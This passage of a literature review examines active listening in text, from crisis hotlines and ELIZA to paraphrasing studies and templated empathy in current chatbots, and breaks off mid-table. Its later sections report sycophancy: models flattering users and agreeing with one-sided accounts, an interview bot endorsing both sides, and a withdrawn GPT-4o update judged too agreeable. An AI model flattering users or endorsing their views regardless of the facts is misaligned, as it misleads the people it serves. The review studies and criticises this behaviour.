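In *“Active Listening” in Written Online Communication* (2008), Bauer and Figl had computer science students at the University of Vienna practise active listening in class and then by instant messaging. Nineteen students took part, nearly all in pairs, and chatted for 28 minutes on average. They talked about parties, car trouble and homework, though one student was upset about missing an important lecture and arguing with an instructor. Bauer and Figl concluded from ten chat logs and the students' written reflections that the techniques had positive effects on typed conversation too.

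This evidence is weak. The students were commenting on a course exercise, so they had some reason to be positive about it. Their classmates could also read the logs, which may have discouraged the students from saying anything very personal.

In a later paper that also covered e-mail, *Introducing “Active Listening” to Instant Messaging and E-mail*, Bauer, Figl and Motschnig-Pitrik (2009) again found that people can listen actively in writing. But their participants preferred to do it face to face and found it harder to express empathy online.

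It makes sense that active listening in this narrow sense still works in typed conversation. Bauer and colleagues list seven techniques: paraphrasing, putting feelings into words, asking questions, summarising, clarifying, encouraging, and balancing, which means asking the speaker to weigh one thing against another. Only encouraging involves the voice, through varied intonation. The other six consist of words and come after the speaker has said something, so typing removes the murmurs and winces but leaves most of what a course in active listening would teach.

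The most detailed evidence comes from people in much more serious trouble. *Rapport Building in Written Crisis Services* (Schwab-Reese, Short and colleagues, 2024) analysed 314 text and chat conversations with the Childhelp National Child Abuse Hotline in the United States, chosen from the 1,153 held in July 2020 to cover a wide range of people and outcomes. Most of those seeking help were young, and the counsellors were paid staff, mostly with master's degrees.

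The counsellors' most common technique was validation, such as telling someone that it is hard to live in a house where you don't feel respected. They used it 647 times, in 226 of the conversations. They paraphrased 387 times and apologised 372 times, occasionally for technical faults. They also praised people (268 times), interpreted their situation (236) and asked open questions (208).

A counsellor's interpretation could have a large effect even in text alone. One person described caregivers who screamed at them and insulted their gender identity and sexual orientation. The counsellor wrote that it sounded very hard to be happy living with people like that. The person, who had not said they were unhappy, then revealed that they were thinking about suicide.

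The less successful conversations were about as long as the successful ones but tended to contain more rapport-building statements. The counsellors in them were often vague ("I'm sorry to hear that") or repeated the help-seeker's own phrasing. In the 45 most successful conversations, counsellors were more specific ("I am sorry to hear Mama is sick") and used their own words.

Schwab-Reese and colleagues suggest that specific replies build rapport faster, so counsellors need fewer of them. Another possibility is that counsellors offer more sympathy when a conversation is already going badly. The two extremes had too few conversations for a statistical test. "Successful" also meant that people felt much more hopeful, informed and prepared, felt less stressed, and thought the hotline a good way to get help. The survey had no question about whether they felt heard.

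Several of the help-seekers asked whether they were talking to a bot. A trained human being was reading their messages, and they couldn't tell.

### People who type in face-to-face conversation

Some people type in face-to-face conversations because a disability limits their speech. They use augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), such as a tablet that speaks typed messages aloud. Weinberg, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) held a three-hour workshop with four AAC users and interviewed four speech-language pathologists for *One Does Not Simply 'Mm-hmm'*. Weinberg, who has used AAC for 13 years, says people who don't know him may think he isn't listening when he types.

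Most AAC users produce 12 to 18 words a minute, compared with 125 to 185 for typical speakers, so a typed reaction often comes too late. One participant was still typing a comment on a joke when the facilitator moved on, and she gave up. Typing also takes people's eyes off their partner. When two of the AAC users talked to each other, one asked what kind of jewellery the other made, but the other was too busy typing to notice at first. Later, one finished typing "How long have you been doing it?" just as the other's device read out that she had gone horseback riding, and the question went unanswered.

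The participants made up for this with their bodies. One tapped her forehead, as if to say "duh", before typing "I knew that". Another said that she raises her powered chair to show interest. One of the pathologists observed that people will nod or give a thumbs-up even when their device has "yes" and "no" ready to press, because it is quicker. Four people from one area can't show how common any of this is, but these participants could both type and gesture, and they tended to gesture for backchannels.

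A chatbot can generate a "yes" instantly, but it has no body and can't respond during the user's turn. If it could, the user might still miss the response, because people concentrating on their typing can miss a signal even from someone in front of them.

### What caregivers and clinicians missed

Vafafar, Joel-Edgar and colleagues (2026), in *Words are not enough*, had ten caregivers and seven mental health professionals in the UK try out ChatGPT for emotional support in focus groups, then interviewed 16 of the 17 participants individually. The caregivers had supported people with dementia, neurodivergent people or people who were grieving.

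Many of the participants' complaints were about listening. One professional missed phrases like "yeah, I hear you". A caregiver wanted the chatbot to gather all the information before responding, or at least to give "the illusion of listening". Another caregiver missed the follow-up questions a therapist would ask, such as whether the advice had helped. A third pointed out that a therapist can see she is anxious without being told.

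They also disagreed about silence. One caregiver found silences in therapy richer than talk and took them as a sign of authenticity. Another said that when an AI goes silent, "you think that it is a technical error". A client can see that a silent therapist is still there, but a chat window can look the same whether the program is working on a reply or has crashed.

Some of these complaints are about the particular chatbot. The participants used the free version of ChatGPT-3.5, which is several generations behind the chatbots of late 2026. They also tried prompts such as "I feel overwhelmed, what can I do?", which invite advice. A newer model, or the same one with different instructions, could ask more questions and hold back its suggestions. But no model that receives only finished messages can see an anxious face or murmur halfway through the user's sentence.

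### What typing makes easier

Some of the same caregivers found it easier to open up to a chatbot. One said that people sometimes hide things from a therapist out of embarrassment, but with an AI "you don't feel shy". A listener's face can show shock or boredom as well as sympathy, and typing removes all three.

Users of an older chatbot, Tess, made similar comments. In *Bonding With Bot*, Dosovitsky and Bunge (2021) analysed feedback from 766 of the 7,099 adults who signed up for a chatbot programme against loneliness. About 27% of the responses described a bond with Tess, for example because it seemed caring, open to listening or non-judgmental. Tess itself asked for this feedback, and only from people who had used it enough, so the sample probably leaves out many who disliked it.

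People may open up to a chatbot because nobody is watching them, or because they know it isn't a person. Studies of typed conversation between people help separate these reasons, since there is a person at the other end. Bauer and colleagues review several such studies and report that people consistently disclose more about themselves online.

Text can also be the only safe option. Some children who contacted the Childhelp hotline explained that they couldn't phone because their parents would hear. Without text, they might not have had a conversation at all.

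Typing gives people more control over what they say. Clark and Brennan note that even a short gap in speech can give the wrong impression, so people choose their words quickly and accept imperfect wording. Someone typing can rework a painful sentence until it matches what they mean, and the reader can reread earlier sentences before responding. Writers get no guidance while they type, but they also aren't interrupted. Both Vienna studies found that typing let people finish expressing a thought before the other person responded.

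It is less clear whether people feel better understood in text. Bauer and colleagues cite evidence that people judge each other's emotions less accurately by e-mail and feel more understood when they receive personal feedback face to face. But they also say that people tend to idealise someone they know only through text, because no expression or gesture contradicts their favourable impression. They thought this might strengthen the sense of being listened to, but their participants still preferred to talk face to face.

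## Does paraphrasing make a text agent seem to listen?

An agent can paraphrase, ask open questions and make validating remarks in a text chat, but it can produce many of the questions and remarks without using the user's message. "That sounds hard", for example, suits almost any bad news. A paraphrase has to contain something from the message, so in Clark and Schaefer's terms it demonstrates understanding, while "I see" only claims it.

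Between people, paraphrasing what someone said suggests that you listened. But ELIZA, the first well-known chatbot, gave users their own statements back even though it could not understand them.

### ELIZA

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) described a program that held typed conversations with people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The user typed a message on a typewriter linked to a shared computer and pressed the carriage return twice to send it. The reply depended on a script, a list of keywords with rules for each. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who followed the approach of Carl Rogers, co-author of *Active Listening* (1957).

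In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user types "Well, my boyfriend made me come here", and ELIZA replies "Your boyfriend made you come here". The published script shows how the program produced this reply.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| The program reaches the comma without having found a keyword, so it deletes everything up to that point | my boyfriend made me come here |
| It finds the keyword "my" and swaps the first and second person | your boyfriend made you come here |
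| It tries the first rule for "my", which requires a family word such as "mother" after "your" | No match |
| It tries the second rule, which requires only "your", and splits the sentence there | your + boyfriend made you come here |
| It fills in the first template for that rule, which is "your" plus the rest | Your boyfriend made you come here |

The program only has to swap the pronouns to complete the reply. Its script contains nothing about what a boyfriend is or why someone might resent having to come.

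Other sentences make this lack of understanding more obvious. One template for family members combines "Who else in your family" with whatever came after the family word. In the sample conversation, the user says their mother takes care of them, and the template produces a sensible question about who else does. If the user had typed "My dad died on Tuesday", it would have produced "Who else in your family died on Tuesday".

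Weizenbaum did put some knowledge of people into the script. For example, he ranked "everybody" higher than "I" because he thought that people who say "everybody" usually have someone specific in mind. So when a user types "Everybody hates me", ELIZA can ask whether they are thinking of anyone in particular. The reply shows some insight, but it is insight that Weizenbaum had before the conversation began.

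When ELIZA found no keyword, it could print "Please go on", a typed version of a continuer, or use an earlier statement that it had transformed and stored. Near the end of the sample conversation, the user types only "Bullies", and ELIZA prints a question about whether this is connected with the boyfriend. The program had stored the sentence about the boyfriend because it contained "my", and used it because it had no rule for "Bullies". To a reader, it looks as if a therapist has linked two parts of the conversation.

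Weizenbaum chose psychotherapy as the setting for ELIZA because a therapist is free to appear to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes there is a reason for the question. Weizenbaum thought this assumption helped speakers keep their "sense of being heard and understood", whether or not it was justified. He reported that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, though he gave no numbers.

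He also wrote that one of ELIZA's main objectives so far had been to conceal its lack of understanding. He argued that a more useful program would reveal what it had misunderstood so that people could correct it. A paraphrase also lets people correct misunderstandings, but ELIZA's line about the boyfriend gives the user nothing to correct because it repeats the user's own words.

According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), Weizenbaum wrote DOCTOR as an example to demonstrate his platform and had no illusion that it was intelligent. The programmer Bernie Cosell wrote a copy in the language Lisp, which soon spread over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. It displaced the original so thoroughly that for 50 years people believed Weizenbaum had written ELIZA in Lisp. In *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025), Lane, Hay and colleagues describe finding a printout of the original program in Weizenbaum's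 archives at MIT and getting it running again on an emulated 1960s computer.

### Four ways to give a message back

ELIZA's line about the boyfriend repeats the user's words, changing only the pronouns. A paraphrase takes more work, and so does a reflection (in counselling, a statement that gives back what a client said or implied). Suppose the woman whose father died types, "I was going to see my dad on Tuesday but I had to work late. He died that night and I feel sick about it." An agent could give this back in several ways.

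| Kind of reply | Example | What the agent has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim repetition | "You were going to see your dad on Tuesday but you had to work late." | Which pronouns to change |
| Paraphrase | "Work kept you away on the last evening of his life." | That "Tuesday" and "that night" are the same evening, and that there could be no later visit |
| Simple reflection | "You feel terrible about missing that visit." | What "sick" means here, and what "it" refers to |
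| Complex reflection | "It sounds as though you blame yourself for not being there." | Something she has not said |

A paraphrase can also be a simple reflection, since both stay close to what the person said. In the table, the paraphrase restates the facts and the simple reflection restates the feeling. A complex reflection adds an inference, such as the Childhelp counsellor's about the young person's unhappiness.

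The replies that require more interpretation are also easier to get wrong. "Sick about it" could refer to the death rather than the missed visit, and she may be angry with her boss rather than herself. If so, she can correct the agent, which she would have no reason to do if it had only repeated her words.

Repeating the user's words verbatim is also less useful in a chat window than over the telephone, because nobody doubts that the words arrived intact and the user's message is still on the screen just above the reply.

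### Paraphrasing between people

Experiments on people support paraphrasing less than its place in communication courses would suggest. Weger, Castle and Emmett (2010), in *Active Listening In Peer Interviews*, tested paraphrasing by itself. They had 180 undergraduates tell an interviewer their opinions on comprehensive examinations. The interviewer responded with either a paraphrase or a simple acknowledgement. Students who got paraphrases found the interviewer more socially attractive, meaning more appealing as someone to talk to, but they were no more satisfied with the conversation and felt no better understood.

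That is a problem for paraphrasing, whose main purpose is to make people feel understood. Perhaps an opinion about examinations is so easy to follow that speakers don't wonder whether the listener has understood it.

Weger, Castle Bell and colleagues (2014), in *The Relative Effectiveness of Active Listening in Initial Interactions*, tested a broader version of active listening and got a better result. They trained students to respond to a stranger in three ways. As active listeners, the students paraphrased what the stranger said and, where it made sense, asked them to say more. As advisers, they made suggestions, and in the third condition they only nodded and said things like "I see" or "OK".

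Each of 115 participants then talked to one of ten trained students for about five minutes. They discussed their weekend plans and their biggest disappointment with the university. A lab assistant rolled a die to choose the condition and secretly signalled it to the trained student.

| Average rating | Active listening | Advice | Acknowledgement only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood (−32 to +32) | 17.27 | 14.48 | 11.79 |
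| Satisfaction with the conversation (1 to 7) | 3.81 | 3.68 | 3.27 |
| Social attractiveness of the partner (1 to 7) | 4.02 | 3.84 | 3.65 |

Active listening made people feel significantly better understood than advice or acknowledgements did. It also scored higher than acknowledgements on satisfaction and social attractiveness, but no higher than advice. The effects were fairly small. The type of response accounted for about 9% of the variation in feeling understood, and active listening scored only about a third of a standard deviation above advice. With about 40 people in each group, this is limited evidence.

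The advice wasn't always good, either. In one conversation, a participant planned to go fishing from a boat, and the trained student recommended deep-sea fishing for swordfish. The participant said there weren't really any swordfish where they were going, but the student told them to go anyway.

Weger and colleagues suggest that people may respond to how involved the listener seems, whatever form that takes. Even the swordfish advice shows that the listener noticed the plan to go fishing. In Bavelas and colleagues' terms, paraphrases and advice are both specific responses, whereas "I see" is generic.

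People may not associate paraphrasing with good listening. In an earlier study that Weger and colleagues review, participants ranked 19 behaviours by how characteristic they were of a good listener. On average, they ranked advice fifth and paraphrasing fifteenth. The high ranking of advice conflicts with the usual view, which Kluger and Itzchakov reported, that giving advice is a sign of poor listening.

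The two experiments by Weger's teams don't necessarily conflict. The active listeners in 2014 also asked questions, and some sympathised. One listener ended a long paraphrase about clashing classes by saying they would be frustrated too. Either addition could explain why people felt better understood in 2014 but not in 2010. The 2014 topics were also more personal, though the researchers call them humdrum and expect active listening to matter more in a conversation about something painful.

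Both experiments involved spoken conversation, and in the 2014 experiment the trained students kept up a moderate level of nonverbal involvement in every condition. A person who says "I see" can also show attention by nodding, but a text agent has only the words. A paraphrase might therefore improve on an acknowledgement more in text than it did in the laboratory.

In *Supportive Communication and the Adequate Paraphrase*, Bodie, Cannava and Vickery (2016) used written paraphrases to study which part of a story a listener should restate. Rogers and Farson had advised listeners to respond to the total meaning of a message, including the feelings in it. So the researchers wrote four paraphrases of the same story, each 42 to 45 words long. One restated the events, another the background, and another the speaker's evaluation of the events. The researchers expected the fourth, which combined all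 three, to do best.

They gave 215 students one of three transcripts in which someone described a problem, and asked them to rate four paraphrases for helpfulness, sensitivity and supportiveness. In five of the nine comparisons (three stories with three ratings each), the paraphrases' ratings did not differ significantly. In the other four, the paraphrase about events tended to be rated lowest, and the one about background did as well as the combination. The averages all fell between 2.87 and 3.39 on five-point scales, so none of the paraphrases was rated very highly.

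This result may reflect these particular paraphrases as much as paraphrasing in general. In one of the stories, a student had done poorly in an exam set by a professor who might later become their supervisor, and thought the professor now looked disappointed in them. None of the four paraphrases mentioned the disappointed look, or the stress and frustration the student had described. The raters were also judging replies to someone else's story, so they could decide whether a paraphrase seemed sensitive but couldn't feel understood by it. Since every reply was a paraphrase, the experiment can't show whether paraphrasing is better than other kinds of reply.

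### An interview chatbot that used active listening

Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *If I Hear You Correctly*, gave a text chatbot four of the seven techniques on Bauer and colleagues' list: paraphrasing, putting feelings into words, summarising and encouraging. The chatbot interviewed people for about ten minutes, asking them to introduce themselves and then to talk about their hobbies, the best thing about them and their biggest challenge. The 206 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The version with active listening interviewed 108 of them, and a basic version that asked the same questions in the same order interviewed the other 98.

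The chatbot picked a reply to match the theme of each answer, rather than composing a new paraphrase each time. For each question, the researchers used software to find four or five common themes in about 4,000 answers from earlier interviews. They then trained classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to recognise those themes in new answers. For instance, if someone wrote that they were worried about starting a new job, a classifier might put the answer under "coping with changes", and the chatbot might reply that coping with changes is always hard. If no classifier's confidence was high enough, the chatbot gave a default response.

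People gave better answers to the version with active listening. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 2 for relevance, clarity and specificity, multiplied the three scores, and added up the results for the four questions, for a maximum of 32. The average was 21.28 with active listening and 16.83 without. People also wrote more (126 words compared with 101), rated the chatbot's understanding more highly (13.2 out of 20 compared with 11.1), and were more interested in chatting with it again (3.56 out of 5 compared with 3.07).

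All these differences were statistically significant. After adjustment for age and gender, the chatbot version accounted for about 12% of the variation in answer quality, 6% in ratings of understanding and 4% in interest in another chat.

But Xiao and colleagues used all four techniques together, and they acknowledge that they did not test what each contributed. One of them, encouraging, included replies such as "could you elaborate?", which directly ask people to write more and could improve their answers even if paraphrasing had no effect. Such requests explain the higher ratings of understanding less easily, although people may also see a request for detail as a sign of attention. All five researchers also worked for Juji, the company whose chatbot platform they used, whether as employees, an intern or a consultant.

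The chatbot understood answers about hobbies well, but for the question about challenges, its classifiers recognized on average only 36% of the answers that fitted a theme. The researchers had trained the classifiers mostly on interviews with students, and many of the new participants wrote about money. Several participants said some replies were vague and shallow. Another had said in his introduction that he watched football, and was annoyed when the chatbot then asked about his hobbies.

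So the chatbot did better than a basic one even though its replies were closer to labels than to paraphrases. This could mean that even rough evidence of comprehension helps, or that the basic version set a low standard.

### A chatbot that referred back to last week

*Comparing How a Chatbot References User Utterances from Previous Chatting Sessions* (Cox, Lee and Ooi, 2023) tested paraphrase against exact repetition. The 169 people who completed its three weekly chats about flossing were recruited through university advertisement boards and were 23 years old on average. None flossed as often as dentists recommend.

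In the second and third weeks, the chatbot brought up the previous week's conversation in one of three ways. For 58 people it quoted their words, for 56 it paraphrased them, and for the other 55 it mentioned the discussion only in general terms. If someone had written "My teeth sometimes hurt when I floss", the quoting version repeated the sentence, while the paraphrasing version said "Last week you said that your teeth hurt".

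As in Xiao's study, the researchers had written the paraphrases in advance. The program identified the main point of an answer and looked up the matching sentence. This method kept the paraphrases coherent but could not deal with answers that made several points, as Cox notes in the doctoral thesis that includes this study, *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging* (2024). All three versions of the chatbot responded to what people said during the current chat, for example by congratulating someone who had flossed five days that week. The groups therefore differed only in how the chatbot referred to the week before.

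After the third chat, explicit references, whether paraphrases (*p* = 0.002) or quotations (*p* = 0.044), made the chatbot seem more engaged in the discussion than general remarks did. People in those two groups also disagreed more strongly with the statement that the chatbot was not paying attention (*p* = 0.013 and 0.016), and found it more intelligent. Paraphrases scored slightly higher than quotations for engagement, but the difference was not significant. The researchers made many such comparisons, so the result of 0.044 is borderline.

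Despite these better impressions, the three groups were about equally interested in continuing with the chatbot, and their answers were about equally long. Xiao and colleagues did find differences in both interest and answer length, but their chatbot also encouraged people to say more.

People who were quoted also worried more than those who received general remarks that the chatbot was collecting too much personal information (*p* = 0.023). On some of the other privacy questions, quotations and paraphrases both seemed to do slightly worse than general remarks, but the differences were not significant. Average concern was below the midpoint of the scale in every group. Flossing is a fairly harmless subject, though some people found even that embarrassing. An exact quotation of something more painful might disturb people more.

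Cox and colleagues interviewed 15 of the participants and then showed them all three versions. Ten liked the paraphrases best, five preferred the quotations, and everyone put the general remarks last. One person who had received paraphrases compared the chatbot to a friend who remembers what you said last time, and felt they were not "shouting into the abyss". Another, who had received general remarks, noticed that the chatbot referred to its own question and never to their answer, and concluded that what they wrote made no difference.

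People who preferred quotations tended to see the chatbot as a tool, and some did not trust it to summarise them accurately. Exact words were also useful for keeping a promise. One participant, reminded of a strategy they had agreed to try, was pleased to see that they had done it. But another complained that the chatbot was obviously "just copying and pasting".

Quotations were rated about as highly as paraphrases, even though a program can quote someone without processing the meaning. The benefit may have come mainly from showing that the chatbot had kept the answer, and less from showing that it had understood. After a week, people may have forgotten what they wrote, so even a quotation can remind them. Within a single chat, they can scroll up, so the same quotation would probably seem pointless.

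### Restating with a current language model

The chatbots in both studies relied on replies prepared in advance, while a current language model writes a new reply for each message. It can combine details from different sentences, as in the paraphrase about the last evening of the father's life. Xiao's chatbot could at best have matched that message to a theme. The most common themes in one set of answers about challenges were "coping with changes", "people problems" and "time management issues", so the chatbot might well have classified the missed visit as a time management issue.

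For this reason, the older experiments may underestimate what a good paraphrase can do. They may also overestimate it, because people expected little from chatbots at the time. Cox and colleagues ran their study in November and December 2022, just as ChatGPT came out, and several interviewees were surprised that the chatbot could refer to their answers at all. Someone who uses a current model every day is unlikely to be surprised by that, and may need more than a competent restatement to feel that the model has paid attention.

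Neither study isolates the effect of paraphrasing in a current model, and neither does the robot study by Tran and colleagues, in which GPT-4o combined paraphrases with validation and murmurs. A cleaner test would give one model the same messages and vary only whether its replies restate them, keeping length and warmth constant. It would also need a third kind of reply that is just as specific but restates nothing, such as a suggestion about one detail. In the 2014 study, active listening did only slightly better than advice, even though it included questions as well as paraphrasing, so paraphrasing alone might not do much better than such a reply.

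## When do restating and reassuring sound hollow?

A paraphrase is less convincing as a sign of attention if the user could have predicted it or suspects that anyone else would have got much the same reply. Reassurance is even more likely to have this problem because it need not refer to the user's message at all.

Suppose the woman who missed the last visit to her father adds that her brother was at the hospital and never rang her. A chatbot's reply could go wrong in at least four ways.

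| What goes wrong | Example | Why it sounds hollow |
|---|---|---|
| The reply is predictable | "It sounds like you're carrying a lot of guilt." | The chatbot's last four replies also began with "It sounds like" |
| It fits any message | "I'm so sorry you're going through this. Your feelings are completely valid." | It would suit a divorce or a failed exam just as well |
| It gets the content wrong | "It must have been terrible to be with him when he died." | She wasn't there, which is why she is upset |
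| It agrees instead of understanding | "You're right to be furious. Your brother robbed you of your goodbye." | The chatbot doesn't know why her brother didn't ring |

A reply can be predictable without being generic. If a chatbot opens every reply by restating the user's message, the user comes to expect it, however accurate each restatement is. A generic phrase such as "I'm so sorry" isn't tiresome the first time a user reads it.

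### An interviewer that kept saying "wow"

Some of the most direct complaints about hollow listening come from spoken interviews. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), an AI system interviewed 15 students at an American university about how they used AI tools. The system was a thin layer of software around a 2025 voice version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each student talked with the bot for 15 to 30 minutes, then spent about 20 minutes telling a human researcher what the interview had been like.

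Two researchers sorted all 428 of the bot's turns into seven categories. The bot only acknowledged the student's answer in 116 turns (27.1%) and paraphrased it in 30 (7.0%). It asked for an example or more detail in at least 21 turns (4.9%). The true number may be higher because the researchers put turns with several questions in a separate category.

The students noticed that the bot kept repeating its acknowledgements. One recalled "wow, you really seem to understand", and another said that "it just kept saying, wow, that's interesting". Those who praised the bot's listening pointed to its paraphrases instead. One thought it was "cool" that the bot repeated things in different ways, which made it feel as if it was listening.

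Zhang and colleagues conclude that stock reactions were worse than ineffective, because participants took them as evidence that the bot wasn't listening. A few remarks are weak support for such a strong claim. The researchers did not test whether students who got more acknowledgements thought less of the bot, and 15 interviews would have been too few to do so. They settled disagreements about the categories by discussion and did not calculate a reliability coefficient, which would have shown how closely the two coders agreed beforehand. They had also built the system themselves, and they say that being interviewers predisposed them to notice its failures.

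In the first experiment by Bavelas and colleagues, attentive listeners gave about three generic responses for every specific one, close to the bot's ratio of acknowledgements to paraphrases, so the ratio alone isn't a serious fault. But those listeners were mostly nodding and murmuring while someone else talked. The bot's acknowledgements were separate turns, and "wow" is a strong reaction to an answer about using ChatGPT. Listeners can nod every few seconds without anyone minding, but people notice a repeated sentence. This may be worse in a chat window, where earlier replies stay on the screen, but the study covered only speech.

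### How formulaic are text models?

Older chatbots differed widely in how much support they offered. Chin, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbots' Empathetic Conversations and Responses*, analysed conversations about depressive moods that people had with SimSimi, a commercial social chatbot, between 2016 and 2021. They coded 29% of 3,108 replies as empathy, 26.9% as active listening and 21.8% as open questions. They then sent messages about depressive moods to several chatbots. Replika, another social chatbot, expressed empathy in 28 of 36 replies, while ChatGPT responded with search results in 40 of 42. These counts record which techniques a chatbot used but don't measure whether the reply suited the person who got it.

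Later language models offer sympathy much more consistently. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) divided supportive replies into ten moves, such as paraphrasing, validating feelings and giving advice. They labelled these moves in replies to Reddit posts asking for support. In their first study, three models and 27 people with a background in psychology replied to 101 posts. In the second, three newer models replied to 1,000 posts, and the researchers compared their replies with the top-rated comment of at least 100 words on each post.

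All six models paraphrased in at least 95% of their replies, and most replies followed a similar order. A typical reply might open with sympathy, alternate between paraphrase and validation, and then give advice and information, with more paraphrasing to connect these to the person's situation. In reply to someone whose rage at a computer game had led to self-harm, GPT-4 Turbo wrote that it was sorry to hear about the rage, called it understandable to feel passionate about the game, and listed six strategies, from time limits to therapy.

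This template fitted 83% to 90% of the models' replies in the first study and 60% to 83% in the second. It fitted 40% of the replies by people with a psychology background and 6% of the Reddit comments. However, the template has no place for the writer's own experiences, which 68% of the Reddit comments mentioned and the models in the first study never did. A comment that opens with "this happened to me too" therefore doesn't fit the template even if the rest is conventional, so the gap between models and Reddit users may make the users look more original than they were.

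In the first study, independent raters found the models' templated replies more empathic than the human ones, by roughly 0.4 of a standard deviation. But they rated single replies to other people's posts. Gueorguieva and colleagues compare the template to a cliché, which a user may not notice at first but will recognise after several conversations.

In *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) measured how likely a move in one reply was to appear again in the next. The probability was 0.50 to 0.56 for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 when they talked to real users who wanted emotional support, compared with 0.27 for human supporters.

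Part of the difference could come from length, since the human replies averaged only 21 words and a longer reply has room for more moves. The researchers therefore also calculated how often a move appeared when the previous reply had not contained it. The previous reply made little difference for people but a large one for the models, so the models did tend to repeat the same moves. A standard measure of similarity in meaning did not detect this repetition. Its scores for models and people were almost identical, so a chatbot can evidently talk about something new in each reply while making the same moves in the same way.

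It is less clear whether users mind this repetition. In the 69 conversations that had user ratings, people whose chatbot repeated its moves more tended to be less willing to use it again (a correlation of −0.29, *p* = 0.017). Repetition was not significantly related to how engaged they felt, how positive they found the interaction, or whether they thought they had achieved their goal. Because four outcomes were tested, one result at that significance level is only weak evidence.

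The human replies in this comparison came from Lend an Ear, a platform where people practise comforting AI characters by text. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) used it for an experiment with 968 people in the United States, reported in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*. They also had GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each play the supporter in 100 conversations. Validation made up 24% to 31% of the models' moves, compared with 11% in a random sample of the human conversations.

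The models' messages were also more alike. Kumar and colleagues scored each message by how much its meaning differed from that of the most similar message another supporter had sent in the same scenario, with 0 meaning no difference. The models averaged 0.18 to 0.20, and the random human sample averaged 0.44. This gap is partly a result of the design, which compared repeated runs of one model with messages from many different people. Someone who comforted the same bereaved character 20 times would presumably repeat themselves too. But a popular chatbot does talk to millions of people, so two friends who confide in it may find that it told them much the same thing.

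### Getting the content wrong

A generic reply's one advantage over a paraphrase is that it is rarely wrong. "I'm so sorry you're going through this" contains no details that could be wrong, such as who was at the hospital. A chatbot that restates more of the message risks more errors, and those errors can hurt. Chin and colleagues found cases in which chatbots gave irrelevant replies and ignored what people had said about their feelings.

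The user can correct a mistaken paraphrase, but that may be uncomfortable. The woman in the example has just written about not being with her father when he died, and she would have to explain it again. She may well decide that the chatbot isn't worth correcting.

Tentative wording makes it easier for users to correct a chatbot's mistake. For example, "It sounds as though you blame yourself" is easier to disagree with than "You blame yourself". But users learn to recognise phrases like "it sounds as though", so a chatbot that hedges every inference becomes more predictable.

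### When understanding turns into agreement

A listener can understand why someone is angry without sharing their view of what happened. A chatbot that tells the woman "You're furious that your brother didn't ring" is describing her feelings, but if it says "He robbed you of your goodbye", it is judging her brother, whom it has heard about only from her.

The word "validation" blurs this distinction. Gueorguieva and colleagues use it for both "Everyone has feelings like this" and "You're not overreacting". A chatbot can safely say the first to almost anyone. But whether someone is overreacting depends on the facts, and a chatbot usually has only one person's account of them.

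Zhang and colleagues saw a milder version of this in their interviews. One student said that companies might use AI to generate data and to simulate tasks for new employees. The bot praised these as "great examples" but added that AI could speed up learning and improve accuracy, which the student had not said. When asked about possible downsides, the student described several, and the bot replied "you're right", so it had supported both sides within two turns. Another participant said the bot had "spun its own, I guess, bias". The researchers recommend that an interviewer bot encourage people's effort without taking sides on their opinions.

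In research on language models, sycophancy is the tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy. Gueorguieva and colleagues suspect that templates contribute to it, because if a model validates nearly everyone, its validation can't depend much on whether it is warranted. They did not measure sycophancy, but they cite research by others which found that training models to be warmer also made them more sycophantic, that people prefer sycophantic models, and that talking to one may make people's attitudes more extreme and more certain.

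Users are therefore unlikely to report this failure as bad listening. They may tire of "wow, that's interesting", but agreement is pleasant and, as Ren and Schaumberg found, makes people seem better listeners. So a developer who optimised a chatbot for perceived attentiveness might end up with one that flatters its users.

### Attempts to fix it

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. The company said it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, instructs them not to flatter users or always agree with them. Anthropic's published instructions for its Claude 4 models, released in May 2025, told them not to begin a reply by calling the user's question or idea good, great or fascinating. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude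 in January 2026 also rules out sycophancy and flattery.

Users also complain when a chatbot has too little warmth. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer after users said it was too formal. The changes included small touches such as "Good question", and OpenAI said its tests showed no increase in sycophancy.

These measures target praise and agreement, so a model could follow them all and still open every reply by restating the user's message. A written rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Zhang and colleagues told their bot to ask one question at a time, but 28.7% of the turns in which it asked a question contained more than one.

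Zhan and colleagues tried to reduce repetition by training two small models with rewards for good supportive replies and for changing the mix of moves from one reply to the next. They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, ∑ *Q*(*k*) log [*Q*(*k*)/*P*(*k*)], where *P*(*k*) and *Q*(*k*) are the shares of move *k* in the previous reply and the new one. It is zero if the mix stays the same and grows as the two mixes diverge.

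| Version of the larger model | Chance of repeating a move | Empathy score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Asked to be empathic, no extra training | 0.57 | 3.75 |
| Given a list of the moves and those already used | 0.40 | 3.78 |
| Trained for quality only | 0.67 | 4.62 |
| Trained for quality and change between replies | 0.42 | 4.67 |

Training for quality alone made the model more repetitive, which suggests that the template comes partly from rewarding each reply on its own. Adding the reward for change removed the extra repetition without lowering empathy. Simply telling the model which moves it had already used reduced repetition just as much but hardly improved its empathy score.

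Variety did not always help. When the researchers rewarded many different moves within a single reply, the model often turned the conversation towards itself. No user has yet said whether the more varied version feels more attentive, because another language model gave all the empathy scores and the trained models only supplied replies to existing conversations.

### In defence of the formula

People also rely on stock phrases when they comfort each other. Kumar and colleagues split their participants' 16,975 messages into 29,520 sentences and used software to find recurring themes, which turned out to be full of familiar wording.

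| Purpose | Examples from the catalogue |
|---|---|
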